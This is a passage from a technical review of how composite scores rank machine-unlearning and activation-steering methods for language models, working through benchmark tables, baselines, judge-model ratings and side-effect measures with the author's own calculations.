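Triantafillou and colleagues remark that the field has hardly discussed how to combine forgetting with utility. Among the proposals they list is the Average Gap, the mean absolute difference between the unlearned and retrained models across several accuracy measures. A model never trained on the forget set gets a perfect 0, but so much of the average measures preservation that an unchanged model also scores well. The original face model was right on about 99% of its training photos, roughly 13 points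 above the retrained models' 85.6% on the forget set. If it matches them on the retain and test sets, its Average Gap is 4.5 points. A method that matches their forget-set accuracy exactly but loses seven points on each of the other two sets gets a worse score, 4.7 (own calculation).

### MUSE's measure of privacy leakage

*MUSE* (2024) tests unlearning on news articles and books. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) summarizes its six requirements: the model should not reproduce the forgotten text, answer questions about it or reveal that it trained on it, and it should keep its utility, cope with forget sets of different sizes and handle repeated requests. For the first two, less overlap with the original always counts as better. The privacy measure, PrivLeak, uses the never-trained model as its target:

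PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of never-trained model) / AUC of never-trained model

The AUC comes from a membership inference attack and is the probability that a forgotten text looks less familiar to the model than an unseen one. The SemEval contest uses the opposite direction. According to *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a negative result from the formula suggests too little forgetting and a positive one too much. For example, if the never-trained model has an AUC of 0.48, an unmodified model at 0.02 gets −96%, and a method that overshoots to 0.90 gets +88% (own calculation).

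The SemEval formula loses that sign. It also treats an AUC of 0.5 as the ideal, but Dorna and colleagues point out that researchers rarely find unseen texts that match the forgotten ones perfectly. The AUC may therefore differ from 0.5 even for a model trained on neither group. Dividing by the never-trained model's AUC corrects for this.

### OpenUnlearning's two rankings

The fullest published comparison of scores with and without a never-trained model is in OpenUnlearning. Dorna and colleagues removed 10% of TOFU's invented authors from a small Llama model with eight methods:

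- GradDiff reverses training on the forget set while training normally on the retain set.
- NPO and SimNPO also push the forgotten answers down, but the push weakens once an answer has become unlikely.
- IdkNLL and IdkDPO teach the model to reply that it doesn't know.
- AltPO teaches it plausible alternative answers.
- RMU pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards a random target.
- UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the score of each correct word.

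The overall score is the harmonic mean of three parts, each of which is mostly a harmonic mean too. The paper labels the forgetting part "memorization", although a higher score means less memorization. This part combines four measures, each subtracted from 1: the share of answer tokens the model predicts correctly, how little of an answer it must be given before it can complete the rest, the probability of a reworded answer, and a version of TOFU's truth ratio. Privacy combines four membership inference attacks, each scored by how close the result is to the never-trained model's. Utility combines TOFU's measure with a test for gibberish in replies about the forgotten authors.

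| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy | Closeness and utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-trained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
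| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Unmodified model | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

(The last column and the never-trained model's 0.47 are own calculations.)

GradDiff ranks last when the composite score includes privacy and first when it doesn't. Dorna and colleagues publish both rankings and say that GradDiff comes first without privacy because it forgets too much. They don't mention that the never-trained model, which the methods are supposed to imitate, does badly in that ranking. Their table gives the never-trained model 0.58 in both rankings, but the harmonic mean of its two scores other than privacy, 0.31 and 0.99, is 0.47, so the 0.58 in the ranking without privacy looks like a copying error. With the correct figure, six of the eight methods score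 higher than the never-trained model.

The harmonic mean improves on a plain average in two ways here. It gives the unmodified model 0 in both rankings, whereas a plain average would give it 0.37 with privacy and 0.50 without. It also makes a low privacy score reduce the composite more. Under a plain average of all three parts, GradDiff would rank second among the methods with 0.59, despite a privacy score near zero (own calculations).

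Including privacy in the composite still doesn't guarantee that the ideal, never-trained model ranks first. It does rank first here, with 0.58, but its forgetting score of 0.31 lowers its composite, and a method can raise its own composite by forgetting more. With full utility and its current forgetting and privacy scores, RMU would have scored 0.585, about the same as the never-trained model (own calculation).

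The last column of the table replaces the forgetting score with a measure of how close each method comes to the never-trained model's 0.31. This measure is 1 for an exact match and 0 for a difference of 0.31 or more, and the column shows its harmonic mean with utility. The never-trained model now ranks first even without the privacy attacks, and GradDiff drops to zero. But SimNPO almost ties with the never-trained model, although the attacks can still distinguish the two, since models with the same average recall can differ on individual questions.

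Other papers build the never-trained model into their scores in similar ways. *FIT to Forget* (2026) measures how closely a model's results on the forget and retain sets match the never-trained model's, so the never-trained model scores 1.00 on both. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* measures forgetting as progress from the original model towards the never-trained one and caps it at 1. Because of the cap, going past the never-trained model neither raises nor lowers the score. The formula also uses the absolute value of the change, so a change away from the never-trained model counts as progress. If the original model's overlap with the forgotten answers is 0.9 and the never-trained model's is 0.4, a method that raises the overlap to 1.0 gets a progress score of 0.2 (own calculation).

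Scores that leave out privacy are still in use. The aggregate score in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (November 2026) closely matches the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility alone (own calculation). But the paper includes the unmodified model, which scores between 0.02 and 0.06, and a retrained model as reference rows, so readers can apply the checks themselves.

### Tuning towards too much forgetting

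AltPO, NPO, IdkDPO and GradDiff, half of the methods, all scored lower on privacy than the unmodified model's 0.10. They left the forgotten authors easier to detect than before, at least relative to a never-trained model. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports the same pattern using a measure that compares what the models write instead of how they score a fixed list of answers. Methods that looked successful on TOFU's usual tests had moved the model further from the never-trained model than it was before unlearning.

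The tuning probably explains much of this in OpenUnlearning. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility, and left out privacy because a developer would rarely have a never-trained model to tune against. That choice is realistic, but it means they tuned the methods with a score that rewards excessive forgetting and then ranked them with one that penalizes it.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, ran the same eight methods on the same task but included privacy when choosing the settings. AltPO came first with 0.78, and it scored 0.95 for closeness to the never-trained model under attack. In OpenUnlearning it had scored 0.15 overall and 0.06 for privacy. Differences between the two papers' search ranges may explain some of the gap, but a low rank in OpenUnlearning doesn't show that a method can't do better.

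### When the two reference models barely differ

*OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of comparison to models that read images as well as text. Its overall score is the arithmetic mean of forgetting, utility and robustness. Robustness covers resistance to attacks and to attempts to recover the unlearned knowledge.

| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Robustness | Published score | Harmonic mean |
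|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIP-Editor | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 | 0.647 | 0.61 |
| GradDiff | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.647 | 0.59 |
| UNDIAL | 0.722 | 0.454 | 0.745 | 0.640 | 0.61 |
| Never-trained model | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 | 0.638 | 0.60 |
| Unmodified model | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 | 0.622 | 0.58 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 | 0.574 | 0.17 |

(Selected rows; the last column is an own calculation.)

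After gradient ascent, the model scored 0% on six of seven general benchmarks. It also had the best robustness of all ten methods, because a model that can't answer questions doesn't leak the data. Its published score is only 0.05 below the unmodified model's. Chen and colleagues warn about both effects and advise readers to look at the score's components separately. A harmonic mean would have put this model far below the rest, but two methods would still have scored higher than the model never trained on the data.

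The score for doing nothing and the score for the ideal outcome differ by only 0.016. The unmodified model seems to have learned little from the data it was meant to forget. It answered 39% of the multiple-choice questions on the forget set correctly, against 37% for the model never trained on that data. On a second set of questions about the same people, it got 27% right and the never-trained model got 40%. No composite formula can rank methods reliably when there is so little to forget. Comparing the two reference models before testing any method would have revealed this problem.

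The never-trained model's low rank may also come from an inconsistency in the data. Two of the five parts of the forgetting score measure distance from the never-trained model, which should be 0 for that model itself. The paper lists its distances as 0.150 and 0.337, larger than those of several methods. Chen and colleagues may have compared two separate training runs, in which case the figures show how much such runs differ by chance. Setting both distances to 0 would raise the never-trained model's overall score to 0.67 and put it first (own calculation).

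### Testing the measures themselves

A composite score can only be as good as the measures it combines. Dorna and colleagues tested 12 such measures on models whose training history they knew. To assess the measures' faithfulness, they trained 30 models on the forget set and 30 without it, varying the wording, the learning rate and the length of training. They scored each measure on how well it separated the two groups, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 being chance.

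The robustness test used about 400 unlearned models. Some had their weights stored at lower precision, which adds no knowledge, and others were briefly trained on the forget set again. A measure scores lower if the forgotten knowledge reappears after the change in precision, or if an unlearned model relearns it faster than a never-trained model learns it. In either case, the knowledge was probably still there when the measure indicated it was gone.

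Lee and colleagues noticed that these robustness formulas penalize a change in only one direction. Lower precision can also damage a model's writing, which reduces its overlap with the right answer for reasons unrelated to knowledge. The original formula gives this drop a full score, while Lee and colleagues' version penalizes changes in both directions. Chen and colleagues ran tests like the original ones on an image-and-text model.

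| Measure | Dorna and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength (how little of an answer the model needs to complete it) | 0.85 | 0.88 | – |
| Probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Membership inference (Min-K++) | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

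(Harmonic means of faithfulness and robustness.)

Extraction strength did well in both studies that included it. Ratings of word overlap range from 0.46 to 0.92, so a measure that works for one model and dataset needs to be retested on another. Three of the four membership attacks were the three lowest-ranked measures in Dorna and colleagues' test, mainly because they lacked robustness. This is a problem because these attacks make up the privacy score, the only part of OpenUnlearning's composite that penalizes GradDiff heavily.

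None of these tests shows whether a measure can detect excessive forgetting. The 30 models without the knowledge all worked normally, and the robustness tests excluded any model that had lost more than 20% of its utility. A measure that gives gibberish the top score for forgetting could therefore still do perfectly on these tests. Adding a third group of models, deliberately made to forget too much, would test whether a measure detects the problem.

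Lee and colleagues also propose the Unlearning Depth Score, a measure based on the model's internal activations. They copy activations from one layer of the never-trained model into the unmodified model, just before it gives the answer that unlearning was meant to remove, and record how far the probability of that answer drops. They repeat this with activations from the unlearned model. If the drop is equally large, that layer of the unlearned model no longer holds the knowledge. If there is no drop, the unmodified model can still produce the answer from the copied activations.

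In one case, a model was trained with IdkDPO not to say that an author wrote "historical fiction". An older technique, which decodes each layer directly into words, measured the fact as 80% erased, while the new score measured 21%. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the new score received 0.95, the best result of 20 measures. Adding it to the privacy part of the composite made NPO and SimNPO swap second and third place. However, it stops at 1 once the drop matches the never-trained model's, so it can't show excessive forgetting either, and Lee and colleagues advise reading it together with utility.

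### What to use when there is no never-trained model

One objection to this comparison is that developers turn to unlearning because retraining is too expensive. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) says that a retrained model is typically unavailable, and looks for a measure that doesn't need one. Even for the small face model, the most thorough version of the NeurIPS evaluation requires 20,480 retrained models (own calculation). Triantafillou and colleagues concede that there is no point in using an unlearning method if checking it takes much more compute than retraining. They found that versions of the evaluation that reuse models to save compute mostly rank the methods in the same order.

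*Position* recommends using the strongest reasonable substitute and stating what it is. The best choice depends on when the model learned the data. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* argues that most deletion requests will concern private data that a company used to further train a public model. The public model never saw that data, so its answers can be used to estimate, without retraining, how much a model can guess. The estimate will often be too low, because the public model also wasn't trained on the retain set, which would have taught it the style of the company's data.

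If the data was part of the original training, a tester can write questions about comparable people or texts that the model never saw. Dorna and colleagues did this for TOFU by generating new fictional authors with the original prompts. An unlearned model should do about as well on the forgotten authors as on the new ones. Systematically worse results on the forgotten authors suggest excessive forgetting, provided the two sets of questions are equally easy to guess.

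Some measures also work in part without a never-trained model as a reference. When Lee and colleagues left that model out and used only the drop caused by the unlearned model's activations, the ranking of 150 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.994. That is enough for choosing between methods, but without the reference no score marks complete forgetting, so the measure can't show that any method makes a model forget enough.

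A developer could also evaluate a method thoroughly once, in a case where retraining is feasible, and then reuse it without repeating the full evaluation. Triantafillou and colleagues say this would require strong evidence that the method's performance doesn't change unexpectedly on new forget sets or datasets. When they moved the contest's leading methods to a dataset of handwritten characters, some still beat the older methods after light tuning. They found no settings that worked well for Fanchuan, another leading entry, within the range they searched.

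## Scoring a steered model: the concept, the instruction and the side effects

Steering has no counterpart to the never-trained model. If a user asks about natural selection and the developer wants every reply to mention enjoyable experiences, there is no single correct reply. Researchers therefore have a second language model, called a judge, rate the steered model's replies. Several recent papers reuse the rating scheme of *AXBENCH*, whose formula gives a score close to zero to a model that ignores the concept. The score is much less useful for showing how a steered model failed or what else the steering damaged.

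### Three ratings for each reply

Wu and colleagues gave steered models everyday instructions from a public collection and let them write up to 128 tokens. GPT-4o-mini then rated each reply from 0 to 2 in three separate passes:

- The concept score is 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if the reply includes it minimally or awkwardly, and 2 if it includes it fully and naturally.
- The instruction score is 0 if the reply has nothing to do with the instruction, 1 if the connection is minimal or indirect, and 2 if it is clear.
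- The fluency score is 0 for incomprehensible or repetitive text, 1 for text with noticeable errors, and 2 for nearly perfect text.

A single overall rating didn't work because the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the reply followed the instruction. Without the fluency score, a model could do well by writing disconnected words related to the concept and the instruction.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, specify that it is calculated for each reply before taking a plain average over the replies, so one reply's fluency can't make up for another's missing concept. Yang and colleagues, who use the same formula, state that a zero on any rating makes the reply's score zero. Since each rating has three possible values, a reply can get only five scores.

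| Ratings, in any order | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.2 | 1.33 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Any other set with a zero | 0 | 0 to 1 |

(Own calculations.)

An unmodified model typically gets 2 for fluency, 2 for instruction and 0 for the concept, because its replies don't mention the concept. An arithmetic mean would give it 1.33, the same as a reply that gets 2 for the concept and 1 for each of the other ratings. The harmonic mean gives it 0. It also gives 0 to models that steering has made incoherent. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, strong steering produced a string of disconnected words and punctuation, which the judge rated 1 for the concept and 0 for both instruction and fluency.

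In practice the unmodified model scores slightly above zero, because some replies contain the concept by accident. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.15 to 0.17 out of 2 for three unsteered models. Some *AXBENCH* concepts are very broad. For example, "Statements about the nature and condition of entities" would fit almost any text.

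A baseline of 0.15 matters only at the bottom of the table, where six of the eight activation steering methods that Wu and colleagues tested averaged between 0.03 and 0.17. The table has no row for the unsteered model, so a reader can't tell whether these methods did anything useful. An unsteered model might well have matched or beaten all six, though the comparison is rough because Xenos and colleagues used a different judge.

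### What the overall score hides

A reply that expresses the concept fluently but has only a minimal connection to the instruction gets 1.5 out of 2. Examples from Wu and colleagues show how weak that connection can be. The instruction was to explain natural selection, and the concept was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". One steered model began with "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and thanked the attendees, as if natural selection had been a party. The judge gave it 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.2. A prompted model explained natural selection properly in a cheerful tone, using birds' beaks as its example. It got 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5 (own calculations). The overall scores differ by only 0.3, although only the prompted model gave a sound explanation.

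The instruction score also can't detect wrong answers. Under its instructions, the judge considers only whether the reply is on the same topic, regardless of how informative it is. If steering makes a model misstate a date or get a calculation wrong, the reply can still get full marks. Because the models stop after 128 tokens, the judge also misses any damage that would appear later in a long reply.

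The formula treats the three ratings alike, so weak steering and excessive steering can get the same score. A good explanation of natural selection that barely hints at enjoyment gets 1.5, and so does a long series of happy memories that barely mentions the topic. A developer would want to increase the steering strength in the first case and reduce it in the second.

Averaging over replies also hides how they differ. The average is 1 if half of the replies are perfect and the other half fail, but also if every reply gets 1 on all three ratings. The failed replies could be unaffected by steering, gibberish or a mix of both.

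A published average still limits how many replies could have received a zero. Every reply without a zero scores between 1 and 2, so if the average is m, the share of such replies lies between m/2 and m (capped at 1). Prompting, the best method in the original tests, averaged 0.894, so between 45% and 89% of its replies had no zero. DiffMean, which subtracts one average of activations from another, averaged 0.239, so at least three quarters of its replies scored zero on at least one rating (own calculations). Publishing the share of zeros for each rating would show whether replies failed on concept, relevance or fluency.

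Yang and colleagues built the steering from English data, then tested it on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma-2, DiffMean kept 46% of its English gain in the overall score. FLAS, which uses a trained network to move the activations step by step towards a concept, kept 43%.

| Change from the unsteered model | DiffMean, English | DiffMean, other languages | FLAS, English | FLAS, other languages |
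|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in concept score | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| Loss of relevance | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Loss of fluency | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Gain in overall score | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

The overall scores fell by similar proportions, but for opposite reasons. DiffMean expressed the concept as strongly as before but did much more damage to the text. FLAS lost most of its effect on the concept, while relevance improved slightly.

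### A steering method that beats prompting on the overall score

For more than a year after *AXBENCH* appeared, a well-written prompt was hard to beat. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some words and hardly at all at others, whereas most steering methods apply the same strength at every word. Their method, A-PSR, learns to imitate the prompt's uneven effect at every layer. It scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B, where prompting scored 0.731, and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, where prompting scored 1.075.

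Heyman and Vandeputte say the improvement came from the concept score and relevance dropped noticeably on the smaller model. Yang and colleagues retested the method and published each rating's change from the unsteered model.

| Model and method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
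| 2B, A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| 9B, prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| 9B, blunt prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| 9B, A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |

(English instructions and 50 concepts; a negative loss is an improvement.)

On the smaller model, A-PSR lost more than four times as much relevance as prompting, but it still had the higher overall score. Its loss was nearly a quarter of the scale. Some users would accept that loss because they want the concept in every reply, and others would not, but the overall score gives both groups the same ranking.

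The "blunt prompt" is a fixed sentence that tells the model to include the concept even if the answer stops making sense. It lost about 13 times as much relevance as the tailored prompt, but its overall gain was only 0.04 lower, so the two prompts look nearly interchangeable to anyone who reads only the last column.

A-PSR's lead also depends on having enough training data. The results in the table used 144 examples per concept. In a separate test with 24, prompting scored higher than A-PSR on both models, 0.79 to 0.63 on one and 1.06 to 0.91 on the other.

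### Averages and gates that reward inaction

Other ways of scoring steering give much higher scores to a model that does nothing. Heyman and Vandeputte also used IFEval, a test in which a script checks whether a reply follows a formatting instruction, such as dividing the answer into sections. They left the instruction out of the prompt and tried to produce the format by steering alone. A judge model rated the replies' coherence.

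| Phi-3-mini | Instruction accuracy | Coherence | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 11.9 | 92.4 | 52 | 21 |
| Same push at every word, one layer | 11.6 | 91.6 | 52 | 21 |
| Earlier steering method | 29.0 | 86.5 | 58 | 43 |
| A-PSR | 69.0 | 85.4 | 77 | 76 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 72.5 | 84.6 | 79 | 78 |

(The last two columns are own calculations; the A-PSR row is the version trained to reproduce the prompted replies.)

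With an arithmetic mean, the unsteered model scores 52 out of 100, only six points less than a method that more than doubled its accuracy. The harmonic mean widens the gap to 22 points, but still gives the unsteered model 21 because about one in eight of that model's replies happen to have the required format. Subtracting this baseline from the accuracy before averaging would reduce the unsteered model's score to 0. Heyman and Vandeputte avoid the problem by reporting the two columns separately.

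RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether an intervention on a model's activations can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others, for instance the country that the model gives for Paris but not the language. Its score is the arithmetic mean of a cause score, which measures how often the targeted attribute changes as intended, and an isolation score, which measures how often the other attributes stay the same. An untouched model gets about 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, so its average is about 0.5 (own calculation). A method that does very little can therefore score slightly above 0.5.

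Requiring a minimum text quality doesn't help either, because the unmodified model easily meets it. Xenos and colleagues steered models towards the "Big Five" personality traits, such as openness and agreeableness. For each method, they reported the highest trait rating at which fluency and relevance both stayed above 85%. Unsteered Llama-3.1-8B already scored 66.9 out of 100, probably because chat models are fairly open and agreeable to begin with. SEA, an older method, scored 67.8, and the paper's method scored highest at 83.1. SEA therefore raised the rating by only 0.9 points, compared with 16.2 for the paper's method, even though its score was about four fifths of the best one (own calculation). Readers can calculate these gains because the paper reports the unsteered score.

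On *AXBENCH* concepts, the same unsteered model scored 0.16 out of 2. An unsteered model's score thus depends on the goal as well as the formula, because a model that already tends to behave as the developer wants will score high even under a strict formula.

### Harms outside the three ratings

*AXBENCH* misses damage to abilities such as arithmetic, and it can't show whether steering has made a model easier to talk into helping with a crime. Yang and colleagues describe two other benchmarks, both from 2026, with broader tests. SteeringSafety covers nine safety-related areas and tests whether steering a model in one of them also changes its behaviour in others. FaithSteer-BENCH tests whether steering would be reliable in real use by checking whether it works under normal conditions, whether the model keeps its abilities, and whether the effect survives when conditions change. It doesn't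 measure writing quality or safety, and it tests each method at only one strength.

Yang and colleagues built SteerScope to cover more of these harms at once. They compared 23 methods on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. Nineteen of the methods steer activations, two use prompts and two retrain some or all of the weights. There are 15 measures:

- one for how strongly the concept appears
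- eleven for side effects: relevance, fluency, knowledge (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE), mathematics, formatting instructions (IFEval), truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones
- three for how well the steering carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data

The cheaper tests cover 500 concepts, and the expensive ones cover 50.

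The comparison also includes the Random control, a vector built from shuffled labels. On the 9B model it raised the overall score by 0.027, which can only come from chance and from picking the best steering strength. Two of the 23 methods did worse. The control shows how large a gain has to be before it means anything, and it takes no more compute to run than DiffMean.

A-PSR again expressed the concept more strongly than prompting. At its chosen strength, it raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, but it also worsened the eleven side effects by an average of 0.11 and 0.12, on a scale where 1 is the full range of every measure. No activation steering method beat the tailored prompt on the concept without doing more damage. Methods that learn the steering adjustment through training generally did less damage for the same effect than those that calculate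 it from average activations. For most adjustable methods, a stronger effect on the concept came with more damage.

Some side effects were improvements. Weak steering towards certain concepts slightly raised MMLU scores, and steering in the opposite direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Yang and colleagues conclude that the concept itself interacts with the ability being tested, since a general disturbance would presumably have affected scores similarly in both directions.

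The methods also ranked differently depending on which side effect was measured, especially on the smaller model. In particular, the ranking by refusal of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others. A method that looks safe on one measure may therefore do badly on another, which is hard to see once the eleven measures are merged.

### SteerScope's own composite

SteerScope keeps the concept score separate from the side effects, which prevents a strong effect from paying for damage. But the side-effect figure is itself a composite, and it has some of the weaknesses it was meant to expose. For every measure on which higher is better, the loss is

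d = (unsteered score − steered score) / range of the measure

and for measures such as bias the sign is reversed. The composite is the plain average of the eleven losses. An improvement counts as a negative loss, so gains cancel losses. If a model becomes ten points worse at mathematics and ten points more truthful, the composite shows no side effects at all.

An average loss of 0.12 across eleven measures can also hide a concentrated failure. The total loss is 1.32, which could be 0.12 on every measure, or 0.66 on two measures and zero on the other nine (own calculation).

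The scale is also misleading, because a model can't lose 1 on every measure. No model starts with perfect scores, and a broken one still scores at chance on multiple-choice tests. A model that writes nonsense even improves on both refusal measures, since it neither helps with harmful requests nor refuses harmless ones. The next table gives an example with invented but plausible scores.

| Measure | Unsteered | Wrecked | Loss |
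|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Fluency | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Formatting instructions | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Knowledge, four options | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Language understanding | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Truthfulness, two options | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Social bias, two measures | 0.10 each | 0.10 each | 0 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
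| Refusal of harmless requests | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Average of the eleven | | | 0.33 |

(Own illustration.)

In this example, total destruction scores only 0.33, so A-PSR's 0.12 would be more than a third of the way there, although most readers would take it for an eighth. Dividing each loss by the largest realistic loss would correct the scale, and setting negative losses to zero would stop gains from cancelling losses.

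Weighting the eleven measures equally is also a choice. Five of them concern safety and reliability, five concern abilities and only one concerns fluency. Yang and colleagues tested whether the choice of weights affects their main result by drawing a million random sets of weights. For each set, they checked whether any other method had both a higher concept score and a lower side-effect composite than the tailored prompt.

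| Weights | No method beats prompting on both, 2B | No method beats prompting on both, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100% | 100% |
| Any combination equally likely | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Concentrated on a few measures | 88.6% | 92.1% |

Few papers on composite scores include a check this thorough. The weights affect the result only for people who care about a few side effects and little else. For roughly one in ten of those weightings, some other method is better than prompting on both counts.

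However, passing the test doesn't make prompting the best choice for everyone. Any method with the highest concept score passes automatically, because no other method can beat it on both measures. Reweighting doesn't prevent cancelling either, because each of the million composites still subtracts gains from losses. Repeating the test with negative losses set to zero would need no new experiments.

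The results also come from two fairly small models released in 2024, and the mathematics test uses only the easiest level of problems. The gap between the 2B and 9B results suggests that larger models follow prompts better, so prompting may be even harder to beat on current systems. These experiments don't show whether the side effects of steering would grow or shrink on those systems.

### How well judges agree with people

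All of the *AXBENCH* ratings depend on a judge model. According to Yang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues checked the judge against five people who each rated 30 steered replies. The judge agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with one another, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.57 respectively.

That is only limited reassurance, because people didn't agree very closely with each other. With a correlation of 0.57, one person's ratings account for only about a third of the variation in another's (own calculation). Random disagreement has little effect on an average over thousands of replies, and most scores in *AXBENCH* for a method at one layer of one model rest on 2,500 replies. But if a judge consistently scores one method's style too high, the error doesn't average out, and a correlation across 30 replies would hardly reveal it.

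Xenos and colleagues ran a more useful test, comparing the judge's ranking of the methods with people's. They had 23 people rate 296 replies without knowing which method had produced each one, and the two rankings matched. Their judge was Qwen-2.5-32B, so the result supports this way of scoring more than it supports GPT-4o-mini in particular.

Jørgensen and Hansen are more doubtful about using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In a small trial, Danish students gave higher ratings than GPT-4o-mini on some of the scores, though there was no clear sign that the judge favoured particular methods. Jørgensen and Hansen also found several replies that matched the concept closely or fully but got a concept score of 0. They suggest showing the judge a few rated examples first.

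The zero rule can magnify errors of this kind. If the judge wrongly lowers a concept score from 2 to 1 in an otherwise perfect reply, the overall score falls from 2 to 1.5. If it wrongly lowers the score for a faint but real concept from 1 to 0, the overall score falls from 1.5 to 0 (own calculations). The rule catches interventions that do nothing, but it also makes the result depend heavily on whether a concept is faint or absent, which is probably the hardest call for a judge to make.

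Wu and colleagues publish two replies from their own method, ReFT-r1, at different strengths. One explains natural selection without including the concept, and the other describes a picnic without mentioning natural selection. Both are rated 0 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, although the second is labelled fluent but irrelevant in its heading. Either the ratings were copied incorrectly or the judge got all three wrong for the picnic reply.

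The description of the concept also affects the score. The features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of separate directions, come with short labels written by a language model. If a label is wrong, steering with that feature produces text that doesn't match the label, and the judge gives it a 0. Jørgensen and Hansen instead chose features and labels using the tags that people attach to Stack Exchange posts. On several topics, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA, a common method of light retraining that had been far ahead of sparse autoencoders in the original results. Prompting scores improved too, possibly because the new labels were simpler. Wu and colleagues had warned that poor labels might partly explain the low scores. A low overall score can therefore mean either that the steering failed or that the model did what the feature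 stands for but the label was wrong.

Small differences in procedure make it risky to compare scores from different papers. Wu and colleagues' judge gives a 1 if the concept appears awkwardly, while the version that Yang and colleagues print gives a 1 if the concept isn't obvious. A clumsy but unmistakable mention could therefore get a 1 from the first judge and a 2 from the second. Wu and colleagues report a score of 0.32 for plain difference-of-means steering of Gemma-2-9B at layer 20. Xenos and colleagues, using another judge and other settings, report 0.48 at layer 21. That difference is larger than many of the gaps between methods in either paper.

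Some concepts can be scored without a judge. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) steered a model towards particular temperatures. They used a judge with adapted *AXBENCH* instructions, but also searched the replies for the temperature, allowing a small margin. Such a search doesn't check whether the mention fits the sentence, and it is useless for a concept such as cheerfulness. But where it applies, it gives a concept score that doesn't depend on the choice of judge, and the replies on which the search and the judge disagree are worth reading.

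## Choosing settings and ranking methods without favouring hidden failures

Most interventions have a setting that controls how strongly they act, such as a steering strength or the learning rate of an unlearning run. Researchers usually try several values and keep the one with the best composite score, so a flaw in the formula affects which model they choose as well as the score they publish. The search tends to find a damaged model if the score hardly penalizes damage, or a setting that does almost nothing if an unchanged model scores highly.

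### A sweep over five strengths

Suppose a developer tries five strengths. The last column rejects any setting with preservation below 0.80 and otherwise takes the harmonic mean.

| Strength | Efficacy | Preservation | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Gated harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.69 | **0.69** |
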